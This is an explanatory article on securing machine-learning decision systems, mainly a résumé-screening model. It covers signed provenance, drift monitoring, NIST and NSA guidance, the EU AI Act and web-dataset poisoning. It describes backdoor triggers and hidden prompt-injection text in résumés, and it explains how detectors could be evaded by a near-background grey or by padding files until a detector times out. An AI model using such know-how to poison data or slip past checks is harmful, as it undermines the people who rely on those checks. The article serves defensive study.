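# Security controls for machine learning systems that make decisions: signed data, drift monitoring and explanations for audit

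## What can go wrong with a model that decides, and what a control is

A machine learning model is a program whose rules come from examples. Its builders collect past cases, label each with the right answer, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels. Organisations now let such models decide, with little human involvement, who gets a job interview or a loan, which patient needs attention first and when a machine needs repair. Anyone who can manipulate a system's data can manipulate its logic, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Ordinary mistakes in the data can do the same damage.

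A security control is a technical or organisational safeguard that an organisation puts in place against a named risk and that someone can check. In its glossary entry for *security control*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the purpose as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A lock on the server room is a control, and so is a rule that two people must approve any change to the training data. Official lists of controls are long, but three of them matter particularly for models that make decisions: signed records of where the data came from, monitoring for changes in the data that reach the model, and explanations that let an outsider check a decision.

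### A hiring model, from first data to retraining

Suppose a company wants a model to rank job applications. It gathers several years of old applications and tries to label each one by how well the person later did in the job. The first problem is accidental. Rejected applicants have no job performance to record, so the company can label only the applications of people it hired. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) has the same gap in its data on applications from Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short online jobs. Someone hired despite a poor cover letter may have had some other strength, so the data probably understate how much the letter matters. The company's model would have the same distortion.

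An attacker at this stage would try data poisoning, which means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. For instance, a data supplier could slip in a few hundred invented applications. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's vocabulary for this family of attacks.

Duplicate records can skew the model during training, and if some applications are in both the training set and the test set, the test score will overstate the model's performance. An attacker with access to the storage could change labels after collection or replace the finished model file. The worst kind of tampering creates a backdoor, behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, if every poisoned application mentions a certain made-up certificate and is labelled "excellent",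 the model may learn to favour applications that mention it. Ordinary tests will miss this because no ordinary applicant has the certificate.

Once the model is in use, the accidents happen in the systems that supply its data. Suppose the applicants' work histories are in a separate table, and a software update changes the format of the identification numbers. The two tables no longer match up, so the system fills the gaps with zeros without crashing, and every applicant now appears to have no experience.

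The attacker may now be a job applicant who hides text in a résumé. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting firm hireEZ for text that software extracts but a human reader cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. The search flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%. Fewer than one in ten of these contained instructions to the large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that might read the file. The rest held hidden keywords, mostly lists of skills. In the collection that goes back furthest, the share flagged was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. The data did not include hiring decisions, so it is unknown whether hidden text ever got anyone an interview.

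After a year or two, the company retrains the model on newer applications. The old model chose which of these applicants reached an interview, so its mistakes affect the labels the new model learns from. If an applicant hid keywords in a résumé, got the job and did well, that résumé enters the new training set as an example of a successful hire. The NSA guidance recommends fresh validation whenever new data or user feedback goes into a model, and the same security for that data as for the original training set.

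### Digests, signatures and records of origin

The hiring company can use a digest to check whether its training data has changed. A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of, say, 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes the digest, and with a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. The company can compute the digest when it finishes collecting the data, compute it again just before training, and compare the two.

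A digest stored beside a file may not reveal tampering, because someone who can replace the file can often replace the digest too. A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of matching keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that the signer publishes. Signing software computes the file's digest and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the public key can then verify that the holder of the private key signed the file and that it has not changed since. An attacker without the private key can still alter the file, but the check will then fail.

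Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and what people have done to it since. The NSA guidance recommends signing the original data, having each person who revises the data sign the revision, and keeping the history in a ledger that allows additions but not deletions. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact. For example, the company might attest that a model came from a particular training set, identifying each by its digest.

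Signatures and attestations do not show whether the data are true. If a careless manager gave 500 good employees the wrong rating, the signature on that file will still verify. The same goes for data poisoned before signing and for an attestation whose signer lied. The guidance makes this point about signed metadata on media files, which on its own does not let anyone determine whether the content is "true". A valid signature does narrow an investigation, because any tampering must have happened before the signing or with the signer's key, and the investigator knows whose key that was.

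### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in how inputs relate to the right answer. Statisticians write x for the inputs (everything in the application) and y for the right answer (whether the person will do well). They distinguish three kinds of drift by what changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while P(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then given cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the model was not trained on cartoons.

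In prior probability shift, the mix of outcomes P(y) changes, while cases with a given outcome look as they did before. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, list seven other names for it in the literature, including "label shift" and "target shift". Suppose employers hire one applicant in ten, and a certain profile is four times as common among the hired as among the rejected. An applicant with that profile has a 31% chance of being hired (odds of 4 to 9). If employers now hire only 4.5% of applicants, that chance falls to 16%, but a model that nobody has updated will still return 31%.

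Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so the same application should now get a different answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the strict definition, in which the distribution of inputs does not change.

In practice, the three kinds of change usually occur together. Galdin and Silbert compared about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The inputs changed, with the average proposal growing from 89 to 111 words. The mix of outcomes changed too. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63 while employers filled almost the same share of jobs, which implies that the success rate per application fell to 0.45 of its old level. The relation between inputs and outcomes also changed. They had a language model grade proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one fitted the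 job. Before ChatGPT, each extra point was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the worker, once hired, would finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards the link was zero. The later figure is based on only 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 before, but its margin of error still excludes anything close to the old value. A hiring model that had learned to favor tailored proposals would have kept favoring them after they stopped predicting five-star ratings.

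A monitor that watches only the inputs would have detected the longer proposals but not the broken link, because statistics computed from inputs alone don't depend on the right answers. Detecting concept shift requires labels, which come late, perhaps after a year in the case of a new employee's first review. The opposite error, a false alarm, is just as common. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) separates harmful shifts from benign ones, where the inputs change but the model works as well as before. A monitor that reacts to any change in the inputs will raise alarms for both.

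A correct alarm doesn't identify the cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows why the cause matters, using a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, or because a failed table join, like the one in the hiring example, has replaced their activity with zeros. The paper simulates both cases and tries to estimate the model's current F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that drops when the model misses cases or flags wrong ones. A method that assumes a real change in customers was off by 0.01 when customers had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.41 when customers had changed and by 0.05 when the join had failed. A real change may call for retraining, but a failed join needs a repair,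 and retraining on its zeros would build the fault into the next model.

The NSA guidance gives a rule of thumb that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attacker. Hiring data suggest that both parts of this rule can fail. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than five million cover letters from around the day in April 2023 when Freelancer.com launched its own AI writing tool. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51.8%, starting in the first month, although nobody had attacked the system. Hidden keywords in résumés are deliberate manipulation, yet they stayed below 1% for years.

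### Explaining one decision and explaining the model

An explanation can cover a single decision or the whole model. If an applicant is rejected, a feature attribution shows how much each input, such as a short work history or a missing degree, contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as two more years of experience. An explanation of the whole model describes how it treats applicants in general, for instance which inputs affect its decisions most.

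An audit, which is an examination of a system against stated criteria by someone other than its builders, usually needs explanations of both the model's overall behavior and its individual decisions, because neither kind can replace the other. Suppose a career break lowers an applicant's score by 20 points out of 100, and one applicant in twenty has had one. Averaged over all applicants, the effect is one point and looks trivial, though the 20 points may be enough to get every applicant with a break rejected. Conversely, a hundred individual explanations can each look reasonable while the model rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

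It also needs faithful explanations, which reflect what actually produced the output. A reason that played no part in the decision is worse than no reason. But a faithful explanation can still accompany a wrong decision. After the failed join, the model rejects an applicant with fifteen years in the trade, and the explanation lists "no work experience" as the main reason. The explanation is faithful because the model did reject the applicant for that reason. Somebody has to compare the input with the applicant's real history to discover that the decision was wrong.

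### Three questions for any control

NIST's *security control assessment* entry describes testing a control as finding out how far it is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome, and NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* uses the same wording. For controls on models, it helps to rephrase these criteria as plainer questions and add one about opponents. Is the control in place? Does it detect what it should, and at what false-alarm rate? Does it still work against someone who knows it is there?

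A control can be in place and still fail to check some inputs. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for hidden text in résumés, and hireEZ runs both in production. One applies rules about font size and colour and passes suspicious snippets to a language model. The other uses an AI model to compare images of the pages with the extracted text. In one collection of 83,277 résumés, only 62,029, or about three quarters, got a valid result from both detectors, mostly because the image-based one ran out of time on long files.

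Evaluating a detector takes at least two numbers. Recall is the share of real cases it catches, and the false-alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when nothing relevant has happened. When real cases are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. For example, if 100 of 10,000 résumés contain hidden text, a detector with 87% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 87 of them but also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean résumés, so about six in seven alarms are false.

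Zhang and colleagues ran this very test on three general-purpose detectors, with the same proportions:

| Detector | Real cases caught, of 100 | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87 | 0.9% |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 45.5% |

DataSentinel had 87% recall, but it must have flagged more than 9,000 honest applicants. The other two detectors look for explicit instructions to the model, which most applicants who cheat don't write.

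For the two purpose-built detectors, the researchers estimate that 86.1% and 92.7% of alarms were right. Recall is less certain. The researchers checked by hand 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but a sample of that size can't rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of the passed résumés. That would be some 1,800 résumés, more than double the roughly 720 real cases that the detectors found, so the researchers are right to call their 1% figure a lower bound.

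An opponent who knows about a control will try to work around it. They can get around signatures by altering the data before it is signed or by stealing the private key, and they can try to evade a drift monitor by changing the data slowly. The rule-based résumé detector flags text whose colour is within a distance of 15 from the background, on a scale where black and white are about 441 apart. An applicant who has read the published code could choose a grey at distance 17, which hardly anyone would see on a white page, and would then only have to evade the other rules. Padding the file to thirty pages might make the image-based detector time out.

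Zhang and colleagues found no attacks in their data that were optimised by computer against a particular model, and they warn that such attacks could defeat current detectors. Their precision figures therefore describe performance against applicants who mostly knew nothing about the system they faced. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for résumé screening, is a harder test. It covers nine ways of concealing text, includes an attacker who adapts to the defence, and counts an attack as successful only if it changes the screening outcome.

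## Which controls governments recommend, and how they are assessed

Official guidance mostly lists the controls organisations should have, and contains much less about how well a control should work or how to test it against an informed attacker. For a company that wants to screen job applicants with a model, the two most useful documents are the guidance that the NSA and its partners published in May 2025 and an outline from a NIST project that adapts a general catalogue of security controls to AI. Neither binds a private employer. The EU's AI Act imposes duties, but those for hiring models don't start until December 2027.

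### Ten practices for securing data

NSA and its partners wrote their guidance for organisations that use AI in daily operations, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. They recommend ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources and track the provenance of the data.
2. Use digests to check that data have not changed in storage or in transit.
3. Use digital signatures to authenticate revisions of the data.
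4. Process data on trusted infrastructure, including secure enclaves, which are isolated areas that keep sensitive data protected during computation.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access accordingly. An AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input.
6. Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
7. Store data on devices that meet the US government's standard for cryptographic modules.
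8. Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as replacing personal details with realistic invented ones.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or retiring them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks to data security.

Most of this advice would suit any sensitive database. It is most specific where computer security already has established standards. For example, the agencies name AES-256 for encryption, but they specify no format for provenance records.

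Still, the provenance advice gives a workable procedure. The hiring company first checks its old applications for errors and suspicious records, then signs the dataset when importing it. It stores the records in a signed database that accepts new entries but never overwrites existing ones. An analyst who later corrects a job-performance rating adds the correction as a new entry, notes what changed, and signs it.

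A database can enforce this by including the digest of each entry in the next one. Altering an old entry then changes every later digest, so a signature on the latest digest covers the whole history. The agencies want no single party to be able to manipulate the data undetected. An administrator who controls both the database and the signing key could still rebuild the chain and sign it again, so somebody else has to keep a copy of an earlier digest.

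Append-only storage also makes deletion difficult. The agencies accept that an organisation may need to delete old material, and applicants in the EU can ask a company to erase their personal data. One solution is to keep the applications outside the ledger and put only their digests in it. The company can then delete an application and still verify the rest of the history.

Before each training run, the company should check the database's certificate. A certificate is a signed statement, usually from an organisation called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular owner. If the check fails, the agencies advise aborting the training and auditing the whole database for modifications. This advice is unusually firm for such a document, and it will sometimes be inconvenient because certificates can expire when nobody has tampered with the data. A valid certificate shows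 only who owns the key, so the software must also verify the signatures and recompute the digests to find out whether the entries have changed.

The agencies recommend signature methods that can withstand a future quantum computer. An attacker with such a computer could forge many of today's signatures, which would undermine records that a company needs to rely on for years.

Data from outside sources are harder to secure. According to the agencies, an attacker can gain enough control of some web datasets to poison them for as little as $60. The agencies suggest asking suppliers to formally certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this certification considerably, because a supplier who never checked for poisoned records could sign it in good faith.

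Drift has its own section as one of three main risk areas, along with the data supply chain and poisoned data, though it is not one of the ten practices. Examples of causes include a measurement that switches from miles to kilometres and a merger that changes who normally opens which files. The agencies recommend monitoring inputs and outputs, retraining regularly, correcting errors in the data and combining several models. They also suggest comparing the distribution of new data with that of the training data, but don't say how big a difference should raise an alarm.

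### NIST's overlay for predictive models

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls for all information systems. Each control has a code, such as SI-07, whose letters stand for a family of related controls. NIST also publishes baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. A system has moderate impact if a security failure could do serious, though not catastrophic, harm to the organisation or to individuals.

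An overlay adapts these controls to a particular technology or setting by selecting controls, adding guidance, changing the wording where necessary and filling in values that the catalogue leaves blank. Using an overlay is voluntary, according to NIST's page about the AI overlays.

In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, meaning models that analyse past data to predict outcomes. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives résumé review and credit underwriting as examples. COSAiS, the project's original name, stands for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. The outline assumes that an organisation has already rated its AI system as moderate-impact and implemented the whole moderate baseline. This is a demanding assumption for a recruitment firm that has never worked for the US government, and NIST plans to revisit it.

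The outline has two use cases. In predictive maintenance, a model analyses sensor data from equipment, predicts failures and automatically issues work orders. In candidate screening, a model scans résumés, predicts which applicants will succeed and automates the first round of selection. Either model may run on the organisation's own computers or at an outside provider. The main difference for security is that maintenance data come from the organisation's own equipment, whereas anyone who applies for a job can send a file to the screening model.

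Both models also learn from the results of their own decisions. The screening model is updated after interviews and hires, and the maintenance model is updated with records of what maintenance the equipment turned out to need. The maintenance data has the same gap as the hiring data. If a technician replaces a part because the model predicted a failure, nobody finds out whether the part would have lasted another year.

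So far, the overlay mainly explains how to apply existing requirements to a system that contains a model. The outline covers 11 controls in detail, five of which are already in the moderate baseline, and lists another 48 for possible inclusion. NIST adds guidance to all 11 without changing their formal requirements. The only value NIST fills in is the frequency of vulnerability scans (RA-05), which should take place at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and otherwise at intervals that the organisation chooses.

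Some of that explanation is useful. Under least privilege (AC-06), for example, an organisation would consider giving the training pipeline, the live model and the monitoring software separate identities, each with access only to what it needs. An attacker who took over the monitoring software then could not retrain the model. The guidance on quality metrics (SA-15(01)) is that an organisation should not deploy a model that fails to meet the metrics the organisation has set, so how strict this control is depends on the organisation.

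NIST planned to publish a full draft for comment by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. In early December 2026, the January outline was still the newest version on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project took this name, shortened to COSIS, in October, after an executive order required US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST based the outline on the 2025 edition of its attack taxonomy, but in November NIST (2026) published a draft of a new edition that focuses on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December.

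### Six controls applied to the screening model

NIST has so far listed some controls only by name, and six of these would be especially important for a screening model. Their general wording in the catalogue gives a good idea of what each would involve.

Provenance (SR-04) requires an organisation to document and maintain the provenance of the systems, components and data it chooses to cover. For the screening model, the company would record where each batch of applications came from, who rated the employees' performance and what anyone changed afterwards. If a vendor runs the model, the company would need these records from the vendor. SR-04 is not in any of NIST's three baselines, so an organisation can implement even the high-impact baseline in full without keeping such records.

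Integrity (SI-07) requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and information, along with a planned response. The company could compare digests of the model file, the training data and the configuration with stored values before each use. NIST also lists an enhancement, SI-07(05), that makes the response automatic, for instance by shutting the system down. Comparing digests would detect a swapped model file but not hidden text in a résumé, because the résumé arrives exactly as the applicant made it.

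Hidden text falls under input validation (SI-10), which requires checks on incoming information. The two detectors that hireEZ runs on résumés are such checks. A rule that accepts only PDF files below a certain size is also input validation, but it would not detect white text on a white page.

Continuous monitoring (CA-07) requires an organisation to choose metrics, decide how often to check them and respond to the results. The choice of metrics determines which faults the company can detect. If it tracked the weekly share of applicants with no recorded experience, it would notice the failed table join quickly. If it compared scores with later job performance, it might detect concept shift after a year or so. Tracking server uptime would reveal neither problem. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and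 said it supported continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof is a reason not to rely on a single test before launch, but the company still has to decide what to measure.

Event logging (AU-02) requires an organisation to decide which events its system will record and to explain why these are enough to investigate an incident later. To reconstruct a rejection by the screening model, an investigator needs the model version, the data it received, the score, the cut-off at the time and any human override. The data received are particularly important because after a failed join they differ from what the applicant submitted. Such a log contains much personal information, so the company would have to restrict access to it and decide when to delete it.

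Fail-safe procedures (SI-17) require an organisation to list possible failures and decide what happens in each case. A factory can often stop a machine, but a hiring system has no equally obvious safe state. Rejecting everyone harms the applicants, and passing everyone gives cheats a reason to make the system fail. The sensible default is to send the affected applications to a person, including any résumé on which a detector times out. This can take a lot of staff time. In one hireEZ collection, people would have had to read more than 21,000 résumés that lacked a valid result from at least one detector.

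### How assessors check a control

NIST's companion guide for assessors, SP 800-53A, divides each control into short statements to check. The assessor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", using three methods. These are examining documents, settings and records; interviewing the people responsible; and testing the control, which means operating it under set conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

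To assess SI-07, an assessor might examine the list of files that the integrity tool covers and the log of past checks, then interview the engineer who receives the alerts. The assessor could also test the control by changing one byte in a copy of the model file and trying to load it. If the system refuses to load the file, that is good evidence that the control works, because a digest check behaves the same way for any altered file. The assessor would still need to confirm that the list of covered files is complete.

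The guide gives assessors much freedom over how thorough to be. Each method has three levels of depth and coverage, called basic, focused and comprehensive, and assessors do not have to use every method on every control. A less thorough assessment can therefore consist mostly of reading policies and talking to staff. It would show that the company has a monitoring plan and that somebody receives the reports, but not that the monitor detects anything.

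Even a proper test may check the wrong thing. For CA-07, the assessor checks whether the organisation has established metrics and monitors them at the chosen frequency. A company that tracks server uptime can pass as easily as one that compares its model's scores with later performance. NIST defines a successful control as one that also produces the desired outcome, so a good assessor could object, but only if they understood the model and knew what outcome the company wanted.

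Small tests also provide weak evidence that a detector works. If an assessor plants hidden text in 20 résumés, a detector that misses 14% of such cases still has about a 5% chance of flagging them all. The test can't measure the false-alarm rate, because it includes no clean résumés, or show whether the detector catches hiding techniques that the assessor did not try. To estimate the miss rate or the false-alarm rate, assessors need a larger labelled sample, like the ones Zhang and colleagues used, and they need a new estimate when applicants change their methods.

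The catalogue distinguishes between a control's functionality, meaning its strength, and its assurance, meaning the measure of confidence in it, and NIST wants organisations to consider both. A company can have high assurance in a weak control, for instance when a thorough assessment confirms that a poor detector runs on every file. Penetration testing (CA-08), in which hired specialists attack a system, comes closer to measuring strength, and NIST lists it as a candidate for the overlay. NIST's detailed guidance on real-time monitoring (SI-04(02)), however, describes automated methods that identify attempts at poisoning and evasion but does not specify what share of attempts they should catch.

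### The matching duties in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as high-risk under the Act. It also lists safety components of critical infrastructure, so a predictive maintenance model might be high-risk if railway safety depends on it, but one that schedules repairs to office printers would not be.

Four articles correspond closely to the controls above. As adopted in 2024, they impose these duties on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name:

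| Article | Duty | Closest NIST controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | Manage the origin, collection and labelling of data; look for bias and gaps; use data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | SR-04 |
| 12, record-keeping | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | AU-02 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each; state the accuracy in the instructions; take measures against data poisoning and manipulated inputs | SI-07, SI-10 |
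| 72, post-market monitoring | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use, following a written plan | CA-07 |

Article 10 is stricter than a provenance control. A company that signed every record but had data only on the people it hired would satisfy SR-04 and still have a gap to address under Article 10. Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after release takes in its own biased outputs. This applies to a screening model that learns from the interviews it arranged. Neither article sets a numerical threshold, so it remains unclear what accuracy is "appropriate" for a hiring model.

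Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

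The delay was one reason for postponing the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply to hiring systems. The rules will now apply to hiring, credit scoring and the other uses in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, listed in Annex I, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

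Articles 10, 12 and 15 are among the postponed rules. Article 72 is in a separate chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems and is meant to check that they continue to meet the high-risk requirements. A provider of hiring software therefore has little to monitor under Article 72 before December 2027.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels has only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline does not reduce those demands. Someone who wants strict rules could also object to the delay, because it leaves applicants without these protections for another 16 months.

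The Act also leaves much of the checking to companies. Under the 2024 text, the provider of a hiring system carries out its own conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. No outside audit is required first, although national authorities can investigate afterwards.

### Where explanations come in

Neither the ten practices in the joint guidance nor the 59 controls in NIST's outline include explanations of decisions. The nearest equivalents are event logging and a design principle called accountability and traceability (SA-08(22)), which help an investigator establish who did what, but not why the model gave an applicant a low score.

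Provenance and drift appear in both documents, though unevenly. The joint guidance puts provenance first among its ten practices, while NIST's outline only names it in the list of candidates. The joint guidance also has a section on drift. The outline mentions drift once, under impact analyses (CM-04), where NIST warns that a minor configuration change could cause it. The outline has no detailed guidance yet on changes in the applicants themselves.

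One reason for leaving explanations out is that these documents aim to protect systems and data, while a rejected applicant mainly needs protection from the company's mistakes. Explanations can also help an attacker. In its guidance on preventing data theft (SC-07(10)), NIST warns that leaked information about a model can lead to more sophisticated attacks, and telling applicants exactly what would have changed the decision discloses something about the model. But explanations can also be useful for security. If a feature attribution showed that a certificate nobody had heard of was adding 30 points to some scores, an analyst would have good reason to suspect a backdoor.

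Legal duties to explain decisions come largely from data-protection law and from rules for particular sectors, such as consumer credit. The AI Act, which is neither, adds its own right to an explanation. The Commission justifies the Act partly by saying that, without knowing why a system made a decision, it may be hard to tell whether it treated a job applicant unfairly. NIST lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which is separate from the control catalogue.

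Sector regulators do not always give explanations a prominent place either. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has a framework for examining banks' use of AI. Its 16 components include performance monitoring, testing, and documentation and auditability, but none has explainability in its title. The OCC (2026) intends the framework mainly for generative AI and agents. For conventional models, which would include most credit scores, it refers examiners to separate principles on model risk.

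A company that follows these documents may well make its security team responsible for provenance and drift, and its lawyers responsible for explanations. Someone then has to be responsible for comparing the two teams' records. Otherwise, nobody might challenge a faithful explanation of a wrong decision, such as one made after the failed table join.

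## Web datasets that change after they are published

The hiring company can sign its old applications because it holds the files. Many of the largest public training datasets don't include the files themselves. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022 for training image models, is a list of about five billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites. Curators are discouraged from distributing copies by copyright and privacy law, and by the size of the collection, which would fill several hundred terabytes.

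When a dataset is published as a list of image addresses and captions, the images at those addresses can change later. Website owners resize pictures, redesign pages or stop paying for their domain names. Anyone can then buy an expired domain and put a different image at the old address, which the list still pairs with the old caption. Two people who download the same dataset a year apart may train on different images, and both sets may differ from what the curator saw. Deliberately exploiting this difference is called split-view poisoning.

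People who train language models on Wikipedia use snapshots, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia at a particular time. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but if a snapshot is taken before they do, the bad edit stays in it permanently. Deliberately making a bad edit just before a snapshot is called frontrunning.

### What the 2023 study measured

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could really get bad data into such collections. They looked up every domain in ten image datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. A domain counted as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and at what price. Four of the datasets show the range:

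| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Minimum share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be exposed too. The COYO-700M figure for $1,000 is from the day the dataset was released. Some of its domains had already expired by then, because its curators had spent nearly a year collecting it. The $60 in the joint guidance, which also comes from this study, is the most an attacker would have needed to spend per year to control 0.01% of a dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M.

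This kind of attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out whether people were still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, answering each with "not found". They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. In 60% of cases, the model gave the targeted picture the wrong label the researchers had chosen.

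They found no sign that anyone had done this in practice. They searched Conceptual Captions 3M, an older dataset, for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. Among domains with more than ten images, they found one, which was serving advertisements. A similar search of LAION-400M found none.

Without editing Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into the snapshots of 6.5% of English articles. They based this on the predicted time of each article's snapshot and 18 months of records on how quickly editors undid changes. In the other languages they analysed, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They did not account for bans on suspicious accounts or limits on how fast one person can edit, so a real attacker would probably achieve much less.

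### A digest for every image

Curators can defend against split-view poisoning by computing each image's digest when they collect it and adding the digest to the list beside the address and caption. The downloader fetches the image, recomputes the digest and discards the image if the two digests differ. Someone who buys the domain can still make the image disappear from the dataset, but has no practical way to substitute another.

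The digest has to be computed from the image itself. LAION had already published digests with LAION-5B, but it computed them from each image's URL and caption, so they would have stayed valid even if the image changed.

After Carlini and colleagues notified them, the curators published image digests for six of the ten datasets: four from LAION and two from the Conceptual Captions series. The researchers also added an option to check digests to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets released after the first version of the study still had no digests.

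Digests protect a dataset only if the people who download it check them. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had digests. The researchers looked at the six most popular download scripts for each and found that only one script per dataset could verify the digests. An assessor who read FaceScrub's documentation would have found the control in place, although it did not protect most people who downloaded the images.

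One reason to leave the check off is that it discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their digests. The other 1.8 million had changed, which can happen when a website crops an image, resizes it or saves it in another format. A strict check would reject 62% of the images that were still available and leave the trainer with a third of the original dataset. Since the researchers found no attack in this dataset, almost all of these rejections would be false alarms.

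The loss may also be uneven. If a large photo site re-encodes its whole archive, every picture from that site fails at once, and subjects common there become rare in the training data.

A perceptual hash tolerates more change to an image. It is a short code computed from how the image looks, so a resized copy gets the same code or a very similar one. COYO-700M includes these codes. However, an attacker can alter an image so that it still passes the check but has the intended effect on the model. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a perceptual hash would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

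The NSA guidance suggests that curators periodically download their own data and review anything that has changed. About nine months after the web dataset LAION-400M was released, some 183 million of its 408 million images no longer closely matched the originals. At this scale, software would have to do nearly all of the reviewing, and an attacker could try to fool it.

### Images that were bad when first recorded

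Digests are weaker evidence that a file is unchanged if they were computed after the dataset was published. Nobody had saved the original image files of LAION-400M, so any digest added afterwards had to be computed from a later download. If an attacker had replaced an image before that download, the replacement would match the digest.

A digest, like a signature, doesn't help if the image was already bad when the curator first found it. LAION-5B turned out to contain links to suspected child sexual abuse material. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which has about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. LAION worked with child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links by comparing the dataset with more than 16 million digests of known illegal images and addresses. A per-image integrity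 check would have accepted any image behind those links that had not changed since LAION collected it.

LAION used digests here as a blocklist, so nobody at LAION had to look at the images. But a blocklist can only find items that someone has already identified, and it would not include a poisoned image made for one particular attack.

### Slower and less predictable snapshots

Wikipedia can't check each article against a fixed digest, because articles are meant to be edited, but it can make an attacker keep a bad edit in place for longer. The snapshot process copies articles in a known order, starting on known dates, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given page. Carlini and colleagues propose two remedies.

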